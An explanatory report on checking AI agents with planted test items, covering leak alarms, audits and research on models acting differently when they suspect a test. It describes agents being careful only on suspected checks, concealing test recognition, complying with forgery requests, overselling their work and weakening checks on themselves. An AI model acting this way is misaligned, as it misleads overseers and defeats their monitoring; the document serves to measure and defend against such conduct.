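The safest policy is to use each planted item once, in one copy of the agent, and then retire it. The firm should also retire an unused item if someone mentions it in an email or document the agent can read. *ClawProBench* takes a similar approach to benchmark tasks. It labels each task with its exposure, releases tasks in stages and keeps records of retired ones. The firm can add each planted item's exposure to its register.

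Using each planted item only once takes much more work than reusing it. If each planted invoice takes half an hour to make and check, a set of 50 takes 25 hours. The firm could reuse that set for years if it didn't have to worry about agents recognizing the invoices. If it instead gives ten new invoices to each of twenty copies every month, it needs 200 invoices, or 100 hours of work, a month.

Most of that work is unnecessary. If the copies all use the same model, instructions and tools, the firm can measure one miss rate for all of them. It could plant 20 invoices a month and distribute them at random among the copies, an average of one each. This takes ten hours a month and gives a more precise estimate than giving all 20 to one or two copies. But the firm can't then measure each copy separately, which matters if the copies keep their own memories and gradually start to work differently.

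Exam boards use a less strict rule because they can't afford to write new questions for everyone. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Liu, Han and Li, 2019) describes a common method that stops a question from reaching more than a set share of test-takers, such as 20%. The paper also analyses data from a large testing programme that rotated its question pool every ten days. A 20% limit makes sense when most test-takers don't know one another, but if twenty copies of an agent share a memory, showing an item to one of them exposes it to all.

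The firm can save time by making variants of a retired item, as long as they differ in more than the numbers. For example, it could reuse a discount applied twice but change the supplier, layout, product and size of the error. Someone still has to check each variant as thoroughly as a new item.

Variants also make it harder to compare results over time. If the miss rate rises from 10% in spring to 15% in autumn, the agent may have become less careful, or the autumn invoices may be harder. The firm can avoid this by making a year's supply at once and drawing from it at random each month. But it then has to keep a large stock secret for a year, and some of the items may become outdated.

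Delaying feedback also has a drawback, because the agent can't correct a mistake it doesn't know about. The firm can still look at the results immediately and stop using an agent that does badly. It can also tell the agent every few months that it misses too many duplicate bills, without saying which ones. The agent may then check for duplicates more carefully in both planted and ordinary invoices.

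### A leak alarm

If old planted items leak, the agent's catch rate should rise on those items but not on new ones. The firm can test for this by reusing a few items and leaving the repeated results out of its miss rate. It should reuse items for which repetition isn't itself an error, such as the delivery company's workbooks with seeded flaws.

Suppose the company makes 200 such workbooks and randomly divides them into two sets of 100. It plants the first set in spring, and the agent catches 70 of the flaws. In summer it plants both sets, and the agent catches 86 of the flaws in the first set and 71 in the second. Because the division was random, the two sets should be about equally hard. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points if the results are independent, so the first set has probably leaked.

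If the catch rate had risen equally on both sets, the agent might have become more careful, or it might have learned to recognise planted workbooks in general, which this alarm can't detect. If the rate had stayed at 70% on the old set and fallen to 55% on the new one, the agent might have become less careful while a leak hid the decline on the old workbooks.

#### Small and partial leaks

The alarm will often miss a small leak. Suppose the agent recognises a fifth of the old workbooks and catches every flaw in those, but still catches only 70% of the flaws in the others. Its catch rate on the old set rises from 70% to 76%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need about 850 workbooks in each set. The alarm is also weak if the agent already catches nearly every flaw, because the catch rate can't rise much. In that case, the company can look for old flaws that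 the agent reports without opening the files it would need to find them.

A leak that reaches only some copies of an agent is especially hard to detect. Exams have the same problem when a few people have seen the questions beforehand. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2016), in *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, studied a German admission test for medical students that took half of its 80 questions from previous years. They altered real results to simulate a leak of 11 questions to 10% of the applicants. Their method identified all 11 but wrongly flagged about 5% of the other questions. It wasn't reliable when fewer than 5% of the applicants knew the questions.

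Part of their method is to look for questions that the same people tend to get right more often than their general ability would explain. The delivery company could look for a similar pattern among its copies. If three of twenty copies catch almost all the old flaws but do no better than the rest on new ones, those three may share a source of information.

#### When did the leak begin?

Once the alarm goes off, the company needs to know which earlier results it can still trust. Liu, Han and Li model the chance π*ₜ* that people answer a question wrongly at time *t* as

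π*ₜ* = π₀ × (1 − exp(−exp(*βt* + *α*))),

where π₀ is the chance before the leak, *α* helps set the time at which the chance starts to fall, and *β* sets the speed. A question that isn't leaking has a *β* of zero. If *β* is clearly negative, the method flags the question. It then estimates that the leak began when the chance of a wrong answer had fallen to 90% of its original value.

For example, suppose the agent originally missed 30% of the flaws, *t* is in months, *α* is 5 and *β* is −0.5. The miss rate falls to 27% after about eight months, 19% after ten and 4% after fourteen. Using this method, the company would date the leak to the eighth month, even if it noticed the leak much later. An exam board can fit this curve to a single question because so many people answer it. The delivery company has only a few results for each workbook, so it would have to fit one curve to all the old workbooks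 together. The date would therefore be approximate.

Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If the company checks every month and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has about a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Reducing the chance to 1% per check lowers the yearly figure to 11%, but makes real leaks harder to detect. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) proposes rules for balancing these errors when an exam board monitors many questions over time. A company overseeing agents should tolerate some false alarms, because a false alarm usually requires only an investigation and some new items, whereas an undetected leak could make a careless agent look careful for months.

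After an alarm, it should stop reusing the old workbooks and repeat its canary tests to find the channel. It should also recalculate the miss rate for the affected months, using only workbooks that no copy had seen before.

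## Testing whether agents are careful only when they suspect a check

An agent that recognises planted items distorts the miss rate only if it also treats them differently. *Selective diligence* means being careful only on items the agent suspects are checks. The sorting test can't detect selective diligence because it measures only what a model can recognise.

Suppose the invoice firm's agent suspects 90% of the planted invoices and, wrongly, 10% of the ordinary ones. It catches 95% of the errors in invoices it suspects and 35% of the errors in the rest. Its catch rates are then

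planted invoices: (0.9 × 95%) + (0.1 × 35%) = 89%,

ordinary invoices: (0.1 × 95%) + (0.9 × 35%) = 41%.

The firm would believe that about one error in nine gets through, when more than half do. Planting more invoices wouldn't help, because it would only narrow the interval around 89%.

The gap between the two catch rates is the product of two differences:

(share of planted items suspected − share of ordinary items suspected) × (catch rate when suspicious − catch rate otherwise).

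Here the gap is 0.8 × 60, or 48 percentage points. If either difference is zero, there is no gap. The measured miss rate is therefore accurate for an agent that suspects every invoice equally, and for one that spots all the planted invoices but works the same way on every invoice. If the agent either suspects an invoice or doesn't, the first difference equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so planted items that only just pass the limit of 0.60 would allow a gap of 12 points for this agent. The second difference depends on how the agent behaves, and the firm needs separate experiments to measure it.

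### Evidence that suspicion changes behaviour

Most research on this question has tested whether models refuse harmful requests or misbehave. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, gave 17 models 313 harmful requests, each wrapped in a role-play prompt meant to get past the model's refusals. They then repeated the requests but started each model's reasoning with a fixed text indicating that this was an evaluation. The share of safe responses rose by an average of 33 percentage points. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, it rose from 9% to 98%.

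The inserted text may have worked partly by reminding models about safety, so a suspicion that a model forms by itself could have a smaller effect. The researchers also tried a subtler cue, a memory containing the model's five most recent test exchanges. Models with this memory said they recognised a test in 55.3% of cases, compared with 21.7% without it, and gave safe responses in 64.1% of cases, compared with 35.9%. Five records of ordinary conversations had no similar effect. Even when DeepSeek-R1's reasoning leaned towards refusing, it gave an unsafe response in 94.4% of cases.

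Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, ran two related experiments with OpenAI in 2025. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes them in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. In the first, the researchers removed a model's remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and covert misbehaviour increased. In the second, they inserted such remarks from another transcript into reasoning that had none, and covert misbehaviour decreased. Hobbhahn gives no effect sizes but calls the change statistically clear. He also says it was far from a complete switch, perhaps because deleting the visible remarks doesn't remove whatever produced them.

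Researchers can also use *activation steering* to influence a model's apparent belief about whether it is being tested, without adding or removing any words. They record the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one saying that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference gives a direction, which they add to the model's activity while it works.

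Hua and colleagues tested steering on a model they had trained to add type hints to its Python code during evaluations but not in real use. Type hints are optional notes on what kind of data each part of a program handles. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that steering this model towards believing it was in real use reduced the habit. Adding type hints is closer to diligence than refusing is, because it is extra work that the model did only for evaluators. But Hua and colleagues had trained the model to do this, so the result shows that steering can reveal such a habit, not that ordinary models have one.

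Anthropic tried something similar on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it hadn't trained to behave differently in tests. According to Hobbhahn, suppressing internal features related to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. He adds that some causal questions remain. One is probably whether those features do anything besides signal a test.

### A model that recognises tests without saying so

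The firm can't rely on comparing the invoices that agents suspected were tests with the rest, because agents don't always write down their suspicions. Donnelly and colleagues built a model that recognises tests and responds to them but rarely says so. They call it a *model organism*, a model that researchers train to have a trait they want to study.

The researchers started with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and trained it on 164,470 documents about a fictional company whose models add the section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Qwen learned to do this, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested. The researchers therefore had another model edit those remarks out of Qwen's transcripts, then trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions.

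When the prompt identified the model as one of the fictional company's models, it put the sign in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and in 14.8% of its answers to real users' prompts. When the prompt also said that this wasn't an evaluation, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset in that comparison. When the prompt said that this was an evaluation, the sign appeared in 94.3% of answers to harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, but the model still almost never mentioned a test in its reasoning.

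The researchers then looked for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity before it wrote the marker. They tried many variants of three kinds of tools. The median AUROC over four datasets was 0.66 for the best simple classifier, 0.72 for the best version of a method that translates internal activity into words, and 0.63 for the best version of a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. These scores are probably a little too high because each is the best of many attempts.

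This doesn't show that any commercial model hides its suspicions. The marker also rarely appeared in agent tasks, even when the model was told in the prompt that it was in an evaluation. But an agent could more carefully check invoices it suspects are planted and leave no mention of this in its log. The firm's sorting test also has to allow for crude cues, because the model organism responded mostly to the form of a question, such as a structured answer format, and hardly at all to signs of why someone was asking.

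In ordinary models too, stated suspicion is a poor guide to whether the model internally recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models. In each one, a measurement of internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But across individual prompts, the correlation between that measurement and what the model said about being tested was below 0.19. For four of the six models, it was no higher than the correlation for a random direction in the model's internal activity. Even if the firm excludes every invoice on which its agent voiced suspicion, it may therefore keep many that the agent recognised as tests.

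### Small effects and opposite effects

Some researchers find that suspicion makes little difference. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open models, much as Apollo and OpenAI had. According to Donnelly and colleagues, this changed the models' answers only slightly, if at all. Kissane and colleagues also detected no effect on cheating in their more realistic audits.

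*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared how 15 models reason about cues from users and cues from tools. Models voiced suspicion in 2.7% of the user cases and 0.9% of the tool cases, so suspicion might have caused the difference in reasoning. Excluding the suspicious runs didn't remove the difference. The largest increase in any model was from 0.215 to 0.241. As with the invoices, this method can exclude only runs in which models voice their suspicion.

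Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, ran 23 models through 11 simulated workplaces, such as a company where the model sorts messages for the chief executive. They counted actions that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the model. Across more than 600,000 runs, they independently varied 12 features of the situation, including whether it implied that people would review the model's actions. Implying a review seldom had a large effect, and the large effects it did have weren't consistently in the expected direction. By contrast, 92% of the large effects from giving a model a goal or a conflict with its overseers were increases in bad behaviour.

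Human review is different from a test, and some of these models may have thought they were being tested anyway. The newest Claude models in the study often said they thought so. But an agent that was careful only under scrutiny should have worked more carefully when review was mentioned, and most models didn't change their behavior much.

Suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) edited three models' weights to make them reason about tests more or less often. They then asked each model to use a document-making tool for 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University. The table shows how often the models complied.

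| Model | Unedited | Edited to suspect tests more | Edited to suspect tests less |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

More suspicion led to more forgery in all three models, though the increase was small for Qwen3. Less suspicion made Qwen3 comply twice as often, while the other two complied less. The researchers found no significant changes on two other sets of requests, where a language model judged written answers. They suggest this judge may have missed partial compliance.

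QwQ-32B became much safer when Fan and colleagues told it that it was in an evaluation, and much less safe when Abdelnabi and Salem made it more suspicious. The teams' different requests and interventions may explain this, but a model could also plausibly respond in both ways. It has a reason to refuse if it treats the request as a test of its safety, but less reason if it treats the request as a harmless exercise, because nobody will use the forged transcript.

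The same could happen with invoices. An agent that thinks an invoice is fictional may not check it, since no one will pay it. The second difference in the formula is then negative, and the firm will overestimate the miss rate for real errors.

### Does suspicion make models more thorough?

Results about refusals may not apply to how carefully agents work. Refusing a request takes one decision and usually less work than complying, whereas checking an invoice properly takes more work than skimming it.

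Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, came closer to measuring effort. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, the same tasks worded either like an exam, with formal headings and requests to show the work, or like a casual request for only the answer. On arithmetic problems, the exam wording lengthened the model's reasoning by about 300 to 360 characters. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points at the medium reasoning setting and by 12 at the high one. Each condition had only 50 runs, so even the larger gain may be due to chance.

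They also asked the model to repair 19 short pieces of faulty code. At the high setting, the examination wording increased the share of answers in the required format by 26 points, but the share with the right kind of repair stayed the same. If suspicion only improves how an agent presents its work, planted items remain fairly accurate, because the firm counts the errors the agent finds and ignores the neatness of its report.

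The examination wording explicitly asked for steps, so the extra length may have come from following instructions rather than from suspicion. The tasks were also short, and none of these experiments measured whether a suspicious agent leaves fewer files unread in a long job. An overseer therefore has to measure the size of the effect for the agent in question.

### Three tests an overseer can run

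An agent may catch more planted errors than natural ones because it is more careful when it suspects a check, or because the planted errors are easier to find, even if it treats every invoice alike. The three tests below are meant to keep the difficulty constant and vary only the agent's reason for suspicion.

#### Change the cue and keep the flaw

The firm prepares a stack of invoices with 200 planted errors and has fresh agents process it twice in an isolated copy of the work, using a different version of the instructions each time. One version includes a true sentence such as "This batch is part of an evaluation of your work," and the other doesn't mention evaluation. Because the invoices are identical, a difference in catch rate can't come from one run having easier errors. Suppose the agents catch 40 errors only with the sentence and 10 only without it. The sentence then raises the catch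 rate by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points if the results are independent.

*Value Leakage* (2026) used this design to study how models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in most models. The researchers point out that the note should have had no effect on a model that already believed it was being tested, so hidden suspicion of a test probably hadn't caused the bias.

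The sentence may also work as an ordinary request for care. To test this, the firm can write a second sentence, "Please check every invoice carefully," and run the agents with neither sentence, with each one alone, and with both. The table gives invented results for two agents.

| Instructions | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence | 70% | 70% |
| Request for care only | 84% | 72% |
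| Mention of evaluation only | 85% | 85% |
| Both sentences | 86% | 87% |

Agent A responds about equally to the request for care and the mention of evaluation, and including both has little more effect than including one. It probably treats the mention of evaluation as another way of asking for care. Agent B ignores the request but responds to the mention of evaluation, which is much stronger evidence of selective diligence.

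With more cues, such as a deadline or a named reviewer, the firm can switch each one on or off at random and fit the model that Järviniemi and colleagues used:

chance of catching an error = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁ − *c*₂ − …)).

Here *b* sets the catch rate without cues, and each cue present multiplies the odds of a catch by exp(*c*), where *c* is that cue's effect. If a cue doubles the odds, a catch rate of 50% becomes 67%, and one of 90% becomes 95%. Measuring the effect in odds lets the firm compare hard errors with easy ones, where the catch rate has little room to rise.

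Järviniemi and colleagues also warn against adjusting a test until it produces the behaviour being studied, and then changing one feature. For example, the firm might select 100 errors that its agent missed without the sentence, then add the sentence and rerun only those. The agent will catch some of them just because its results vary from run to run, so the sentence will seem to have worked. The firm should choose the errors beforehand and run every version afresh.

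If the catch rate doesn't change, the agent may be equally careful either way. It may also have ignored the sentence, caught nearly everything in both versions, or suspected a test from the start. The firm can use harder errors to rule out the possibility that the agent caught nearly everything. Suspicion from the start is difficult to rule out, because telling the agent that the work is real would be a lie here. With an open model, the firm could instead steer the model towards believing that the work is real and see whether the catch rate falls. The firm should also steer in a random direction with the same strength, since strong steering can degrade a model's work whatever the direction. In some of Heidari and colleagues' settings, for example, one model returned empty responses.

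#### Compare the effort on planted and ordinary items

The second test uses logs from normal work. The firm pairs each planted invoice with an ordinary one of the same length, ideally from a similar supplier and a nearby position in the stack. For each invoice, the firm counts the tokens the agent wrote (the pieces of text a model produces one at a time), its tool calls, and the files it opened. The firm doesn't need to know whether the ordinary invoices contain errors.

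The planted invoices in this test should contain no errors. An agent that finds an error will do more work, such as opening the supplier's emails and writing a report. If the planted invoices contain errors and most of the ordinary ones don't, even an agent that doesn't suspect a check will spend more effort on the planted ones.

Suppose the agent opens the purchase order for 96 of 100 planted invoices but only 61 of their 100 ordinary counterparts. The gap is 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The agent may be taking more care when it suspects a check. Or perhaps the planted invoices come from suppliers it has never seen, and it looks up the purchase order for any new supplier. To find out which, the firm can give the same pairs to a fresh agent told to check everything thoroughly. If the planted invoices still take more work, they are probably just more complicated.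 The firm can also compare the planted invoices with genuine ones from new suppliers.

Equal effort is weaker evidence than it seems. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, longer reasoning had little to do with whether an answer was correct, so an agent could spend 500 tokens on every invoice and think clearly about only some of them. An agent that writes a program to check all the invoices at once also leaves no record of effort on individual ones. The number of files opened is the most useful of the three counts, since an agent can't compare an invoice with a purchase order it hasn't read.

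#### Give some planted items an obvious tell

In the third test, the firm makes some of the planted invoices easy to recognise. It prepares 200 invoices with errors and gives a tell, such as a file name beginning with "QA_sample", to 100 of them chosen at random. The other 100 have ordinary file names. The random choice makes the errors about equally hard to find in both groups. This test is closer to the real problem than the first one, because all the invoices go into one stack and the agent has to decide invoice by invoice where to take care.

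If the agent catches 92 of the errors with a tell and 64 of those without, the difference is 28 points, with a margin of about 11. But the agent may look more closely at anything unusual. To check this, the firm should give a third group of invoices a file name that is just as odd but doesn't suggest a test, such as "purple_kettle". If the agent catches about 90% of those errors too, it is responding to oddity. This is still a problem if planted invoices tend to look odd, but the firm can fix it by making them look ordinary.

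A lower catch rate on the invoices with a tell would suggest that the agent dismisses them as fake. Equal rates would suggest that it treats items it recognises as planted like any others, provided it noticed the tell. The firm can use the sorting test to check whether it did.

The firm can combine this result with the sorting test to estimate the bias in its miss rate. If the invoices without a tell have an AUROC of 0.60, the first difference in the formula is about 0.2. Multiplying this by 28 points gives a gap of roughly 6 points, so the agent catches about 58% of equally difficult real errors instead of 64%. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because the agent probably recognised a few of the invoices without a tell and checked those carefully.

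These 200 invoices shouldn't count towards the normal miss rate. The tells could also teach an agent to look for planted items, so the firm should use copies whose memory it will discard afterwards.

### Real emergencies that look like tests

An agent that expects tests may also mistake a real problem for a test. Abdelnabi and Salem asked unedited models to forge documents for real universities and for obviously fictional ones, such as "Test University". QwQ-32B complied with 69.7% of the fictional requests and 36.2% of the real ones. Models can also treat requests about real people as hypothetical. Qwen3 agreed to write a fake product endorsement from the actor Dwayne Johnson after reasoning that it should make clear this was a hypothetical example. The researchers didn't measure how often models make this mistake in real use.

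Planting errors gives an agent good reason to assume that any error it finds is a test. With about 20 planted errors for every natural one, it will usually be right. This assumption does no harm if the agent reports the error anyway. But the agent might write "probably a quality check" in its notes and move on. If the error was natural, the firm would then pay an invoice that the agent knew was wrong.

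The risk is greatest for rare and serious events. Suppose criminals take over a supplier's email account about once every two years and ask the firm to send payments to a new bank account. If the firm plants a similar request every month, 24 of every 25 that the agent sees will be planted. The agent may become good at spotting such requests and still fail to treat the real one as urgent. The firm should plant emergencies much less often than routine errors, even though it will then learn less about how the agent handles them.

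The firm can also tell the agent to report every error in the same way, even if it thinks the error is a test, and to record its suspicion in a separate field. This is honest, and it gives the firm a record of which real problems the agent mistook for tests. The firm can use the invoices with a tell to check whether the instruction works. If the agent notices an error in a file called "QA_sample" and doesn't report it, it might also ignore a real error that looks planted.

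The staff who receive the agent's reports can make the same mistake. Someone who knows about the planted invoices may assume that an urgent warning about a bank account refers to one of them. They should look up the invoice in the register before they dismiss the warning. If the invoice isn't there, they should treat the warning as real.

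## Comparing planted results with audits of ordinary work

As in the invoice archive example, an agent can get the same planted results whether it catches natural flaws as often as planted ones or much less often. The sorting test can't distinguish these cases either, because it can show that planted items look like ordinary ones but not that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones.

The planted results would be enough if the planted flaws were representative of natural ones, but checking this requires a fair sample of natural flaws. The flaws a firm already knows about aren't a fair sample, because someone managed to find them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, when they tested language models as code reviewers at OpenAI. Their natural bugs were ones that a paid rater had already spotted in ChatGPT's answers, and people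 found these easier to catch than bugs that contractors had inserted. A firm therefore needs to do a *deep audit*, in which it examines a random sample of ordinary work closely enough to find flaws that nobody has noticed.

### Running a deep audit

Deep audits are expensive when errors are rare. If one invoice in 1,000 is wrong, auditors have to examine about 20,000 invoices to find 20 flaws. The invoice firm can start with a job where errors are more common. Suppose its agent also checks 8,000 employee expense claims a year, and about one in 20 contains an error, such as a hotel bill claimed twice. A sample of 400 claims should then contain about 20 flaws. The audit has five steps:

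1. The agent finishes the claims, and the firm saves its report.
2. The firm draws 400 claims at random, leaving out planted ones, and retrieves each claim as it was before the agent worked on it.
3. Two auditors separately rebuild every claim from receipts, card statements and travel records. They list each flaw and where it is.
4. A third person merges the lists and removes anything that isn't a flaw.
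5. The firm opens the agent's report and counts how many of the listed flaws the agent caught, using the same definition of a catch as for planted flaws.

The firm draws the sample last, so the agent can't know which claims to take care over. The auditors need the original claims because the corrected versions wouldn't show any errors the agent had fixed. The sample has to include both claims the agent flagged and claims it approved, or the only errors in it would be ones the agent missed.

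Nobody should see the agent's verdicts before the fifth step, because an auditor who knows that the agent approved a claim may check it less carefully. People also tend to favour their own work. McAleese and colleagues didn't tell contractors who or what had written the code reviews they rated, but contractors could recognise their own and typically rated them higher than independent raters did. The person who wrote the agent's instructions is therefore a poor choice of auditor.

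The agent may have flagged a real flaw that both auditors overlooked. The firm should correct the flawed claim but leave the flaw out of the catch rate. Including it would inflate the rate, because flaws that the agent and both auditors all missed remain unknown and can't be counted as misses.

### A gap of 32 points

The agent caught 184 of the firm's 200 planted flaws, or 92%, with an interval of about 87% to 95%. It had caught 12 of the 20 natural flaws the auditors found, or 60%, with an interval of about 39% to 78%. The gap is 32 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 13 to 54 points if the results are independent.

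The firm can be fairly confident that its agent does worse on natural flaws than on planted ones, but it can't tell whether the agent misses a quarter of the natural flaws or more than half. To halve the width of the interval for the miss rate on natural flaws, the firm would need about 80 such flaws, so it would have to audit about 1,600 claims.

A small audit is also better at revealing a large gap than at ruling one out. If the agent had caught 17 of the 20 natural flaws, the interval would have been 64% to 95%, which is consistent with a true rate of either 92% or 70%.

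### Finding the cause of the gap

The firm should first check that it judged planted and natural errors by the same standard. If the auditors listed errors of a few cents and every planted error was above €50, the agent may have been right to ignore some of the natural ones.

Next, it can test whether the mix of flaws explains the gap, which requires no new work from the agent. Suppose half of the planted flaws were wrong amounts and half were duplicates, and the agent caught 98% of the wrong amounts and 86% of the duplicates, or 92% overall. The auditors found four wrong amounts and 16 duplicates. Weighted to match the auditors' mix, the planted catch rate is (0.2 × 98%) + (0.8 × 86%), or about 88%. The mix therefore accounts for about 4 points of the 32-point gap.

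The remaining 28 points could mean that the planted duplicates were easier to find than natural ones, or that the agent recognised the planted claims and checked them more carefully. To separate these explanations, the firm can copy the natural flaws into made-up claims and put planted flaws into real claims that the auditors found to be correct. Fresh agents then process all four combinations of flaw and claim in an isolated copy of the work.

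If the agents catch about 90% of the planted flaws and 60% of the natural ones in both real and made-up claims, the planted flaws are easier. If they catch about 90% of both kinds in made-up claims and 60% of both in real ones, they are probably recognising the made-up claims. The swap can't detect an agent that recognises planted flaws by the flaws themselves, so the firm should also run the tests with cues and effort traces from the previous section. With only 20 natural flaws, it should expect a rough answer.

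An agent can also do worse on planted flaws than in audits of its ordinary work if the firm planted flaws that AI systems tend to miss. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to check that an AI reviewer missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler.

### What the auditors miss

Auditors overlook flaws too. In a study by McAleese and colleagues, AI reviewers found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless. If a single auditor finds 17 flaws, there may be only 17, or there may be 34 and the auditor missed half. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) explains that one inspector's counts aren't enough to estimate both the number of defects and the inspector's ability to find them, but that two independent inspectors' counts are.

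Suppose the first auditor found 17 of the 20 flaws and the second found 15, with 12 on both lists. Hyman's variant of fault seeding, which treats the first list as the seeded flaws, then gives a total of about 21:

17 × 15 ÷ 12 = 21.25.

According to *Context Engineering* (2026), this formula is called the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, and Eick and colleagues applied it to software inspections. About one flaw probably remains undiscovered. If the agent missed it too, the agent's catch rate is about 57% instead of 60%.

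The estimate will be too low if both auditors find the same easy flaws. Suppose the sample contains ten obvious flaws, each of which an auditor has a 95% chance of finding, and ten obscure ones, each with a 20% chance. On average, each auditor finds 11.5 flaws, and about 9.4 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 14. Together the auditors have found nearly 14, so the firm would think the list almost complete when it is missing about six flaws. The agent has probably missed most of those six too, so its measured catch rate is too high.

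False alarms that both auditors share have the opposite effect. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, looked for faulty tasks in a 50-task benchmark of airline customer service. They found 25, and later learned that a team at Amazon had already found 24, including 20 of the same tasks. The formula gives an estimate of 30 faulty tasks in total, and the two teams had found 29 between them. Kirgis and colleagues also had two language models look for faulty tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, with 29 in common, which gives an estimate of 40. Much of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from sound tasks that both models wrongly flagged.

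Two auditors are probably too few, since *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors. If the firm can't afford four, it can at least choose two who are unlikely to miss the same errors, such as a person and a model from a different company than the agent's. When OpenAI had both people and agents look for broken tasks in a coding benchmark, their judgements overlapped in 74% of the cases the agents had flagged, and the people were more likely to call a task broken.

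### Reviewing logs from real work

Reading an agent's logs takes much less effort than rebuilding its work, especially if a language model does the reading. Transluce, an AI research organisation, did this for about 8,600 real programming sessions in its 2026 study *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share, and the rest came from Transluce's own staff.

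The researchers measured two behaviours. *Overselling* means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports, when an accurate statement is easily available. For example, an agent might report that tests passed when it never ran them. *Monitor evasion* means weakening a check on the agent's own work without permission. The researchers counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

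| Behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Severe | Transluce's sessions | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

These are real sessions, so the agents had no test to recognise. But the rates differ so much between the two groups that another firm can't assume either applies to its own agents. One SWE-chat user also accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because his projects had explicit review rules that agents could break.

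Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using written rules. The researchers tried the rules on 100 random sessions, read the cases marked severe, and compared the verdicts with their own hand-made labels for a small set. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it. Transluce doesn't report how often the judge agreed with people, and these checks focused on severe cases, so the 34.7% is less reliable than the 1.8%.

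*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* gives more detail on reliability. A model first extracted 29,896 apparent failures from 20,574 sessions, and a second pass rejected almost half of them. The first pass had often blamed agents for things the developer hadn't objected to, or judged them without seeing files that the log left out. Two experts checked 200 of the failures that remained after the second pass and considered 93% genuine. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.6% of all the failures that remained. This is a share of failures, so it isn't comparable with Transluce's share of sessions. Both studies used SWE-chat, so neither is a fully independent check on the other.

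Neither study measures carelessness directly. One counts only failures that a developer complained about, so it misses skipped checks that nobody noticed. Transluce decided not to measure laziness because it is hard to prove from a transcript that an agent neglected something.

#### The case for log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need logs because a pass or fail doesn't show how the agent reached that result. They recommend deciding what the analysis is for, confirming that the logs are complete, checking the judge's labels against people's on transcripts not used to write the rules, and then relating the labels to outcomes. The purpose determines which mistakes matter. Someone searching for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, should worry about missed cases because they can discard false alarms by hand, while someone estimating a rate has to control both kinds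 of mistake.

In the airline example, agents completed an average of 20.8% of tasks on all five attempts. Without the 25 faulty tasks, the figure was 40.0%. Part of this rise was inevitable, because the researchers looked for faults where agents had failed. But many of the faults were plain errors, such as an answer key that required a cancellation the airline's policy forbade.

Critics might object that a language model reading logs needs evaluating as much as the agent does, and that very long logs are expensive to read. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognising one specific behaviour is much easier than doing the whole job, and that the judge reads each log only a few times. Their results partly support this answer. Measured against the researchers' manual review, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 found 92% and 96% of the faulty tasks, but only 66% and 73% of the tasks they flagged were faulty.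 Judges this accurate are useful for deciding which tasks to check, but their raw counts would overstate the number of faulty tasks.

The examples a firm uses to test its judge also matter, because a judge that does well on staged carelessness may miss the natural kind. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that the staged examples in its own collection of transcripts are often obvious and that natural examples of bad behaviour are few.

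### Combining audits with cheaper checks

The firm can use a few audits to correct for the errors of a cheap judge that has read everything. Survey statisticians call this *double sampling*, which means taking a cheap measurement of many items and an accurate one of a random few. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to predictions from any machine-learning system.

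For each expense claim, let *Y* be 1 if the auditors found a flaw that the agent had missed, and 0 otherwise. Let *f* be the judge's guess at *Y*, made from the claim and the agent's log. With *n* audited and *N* unaudited claims, the estimated share of claims with a missed flaw is

(average of *f* over the *N* unaudited claims) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* audited claims).

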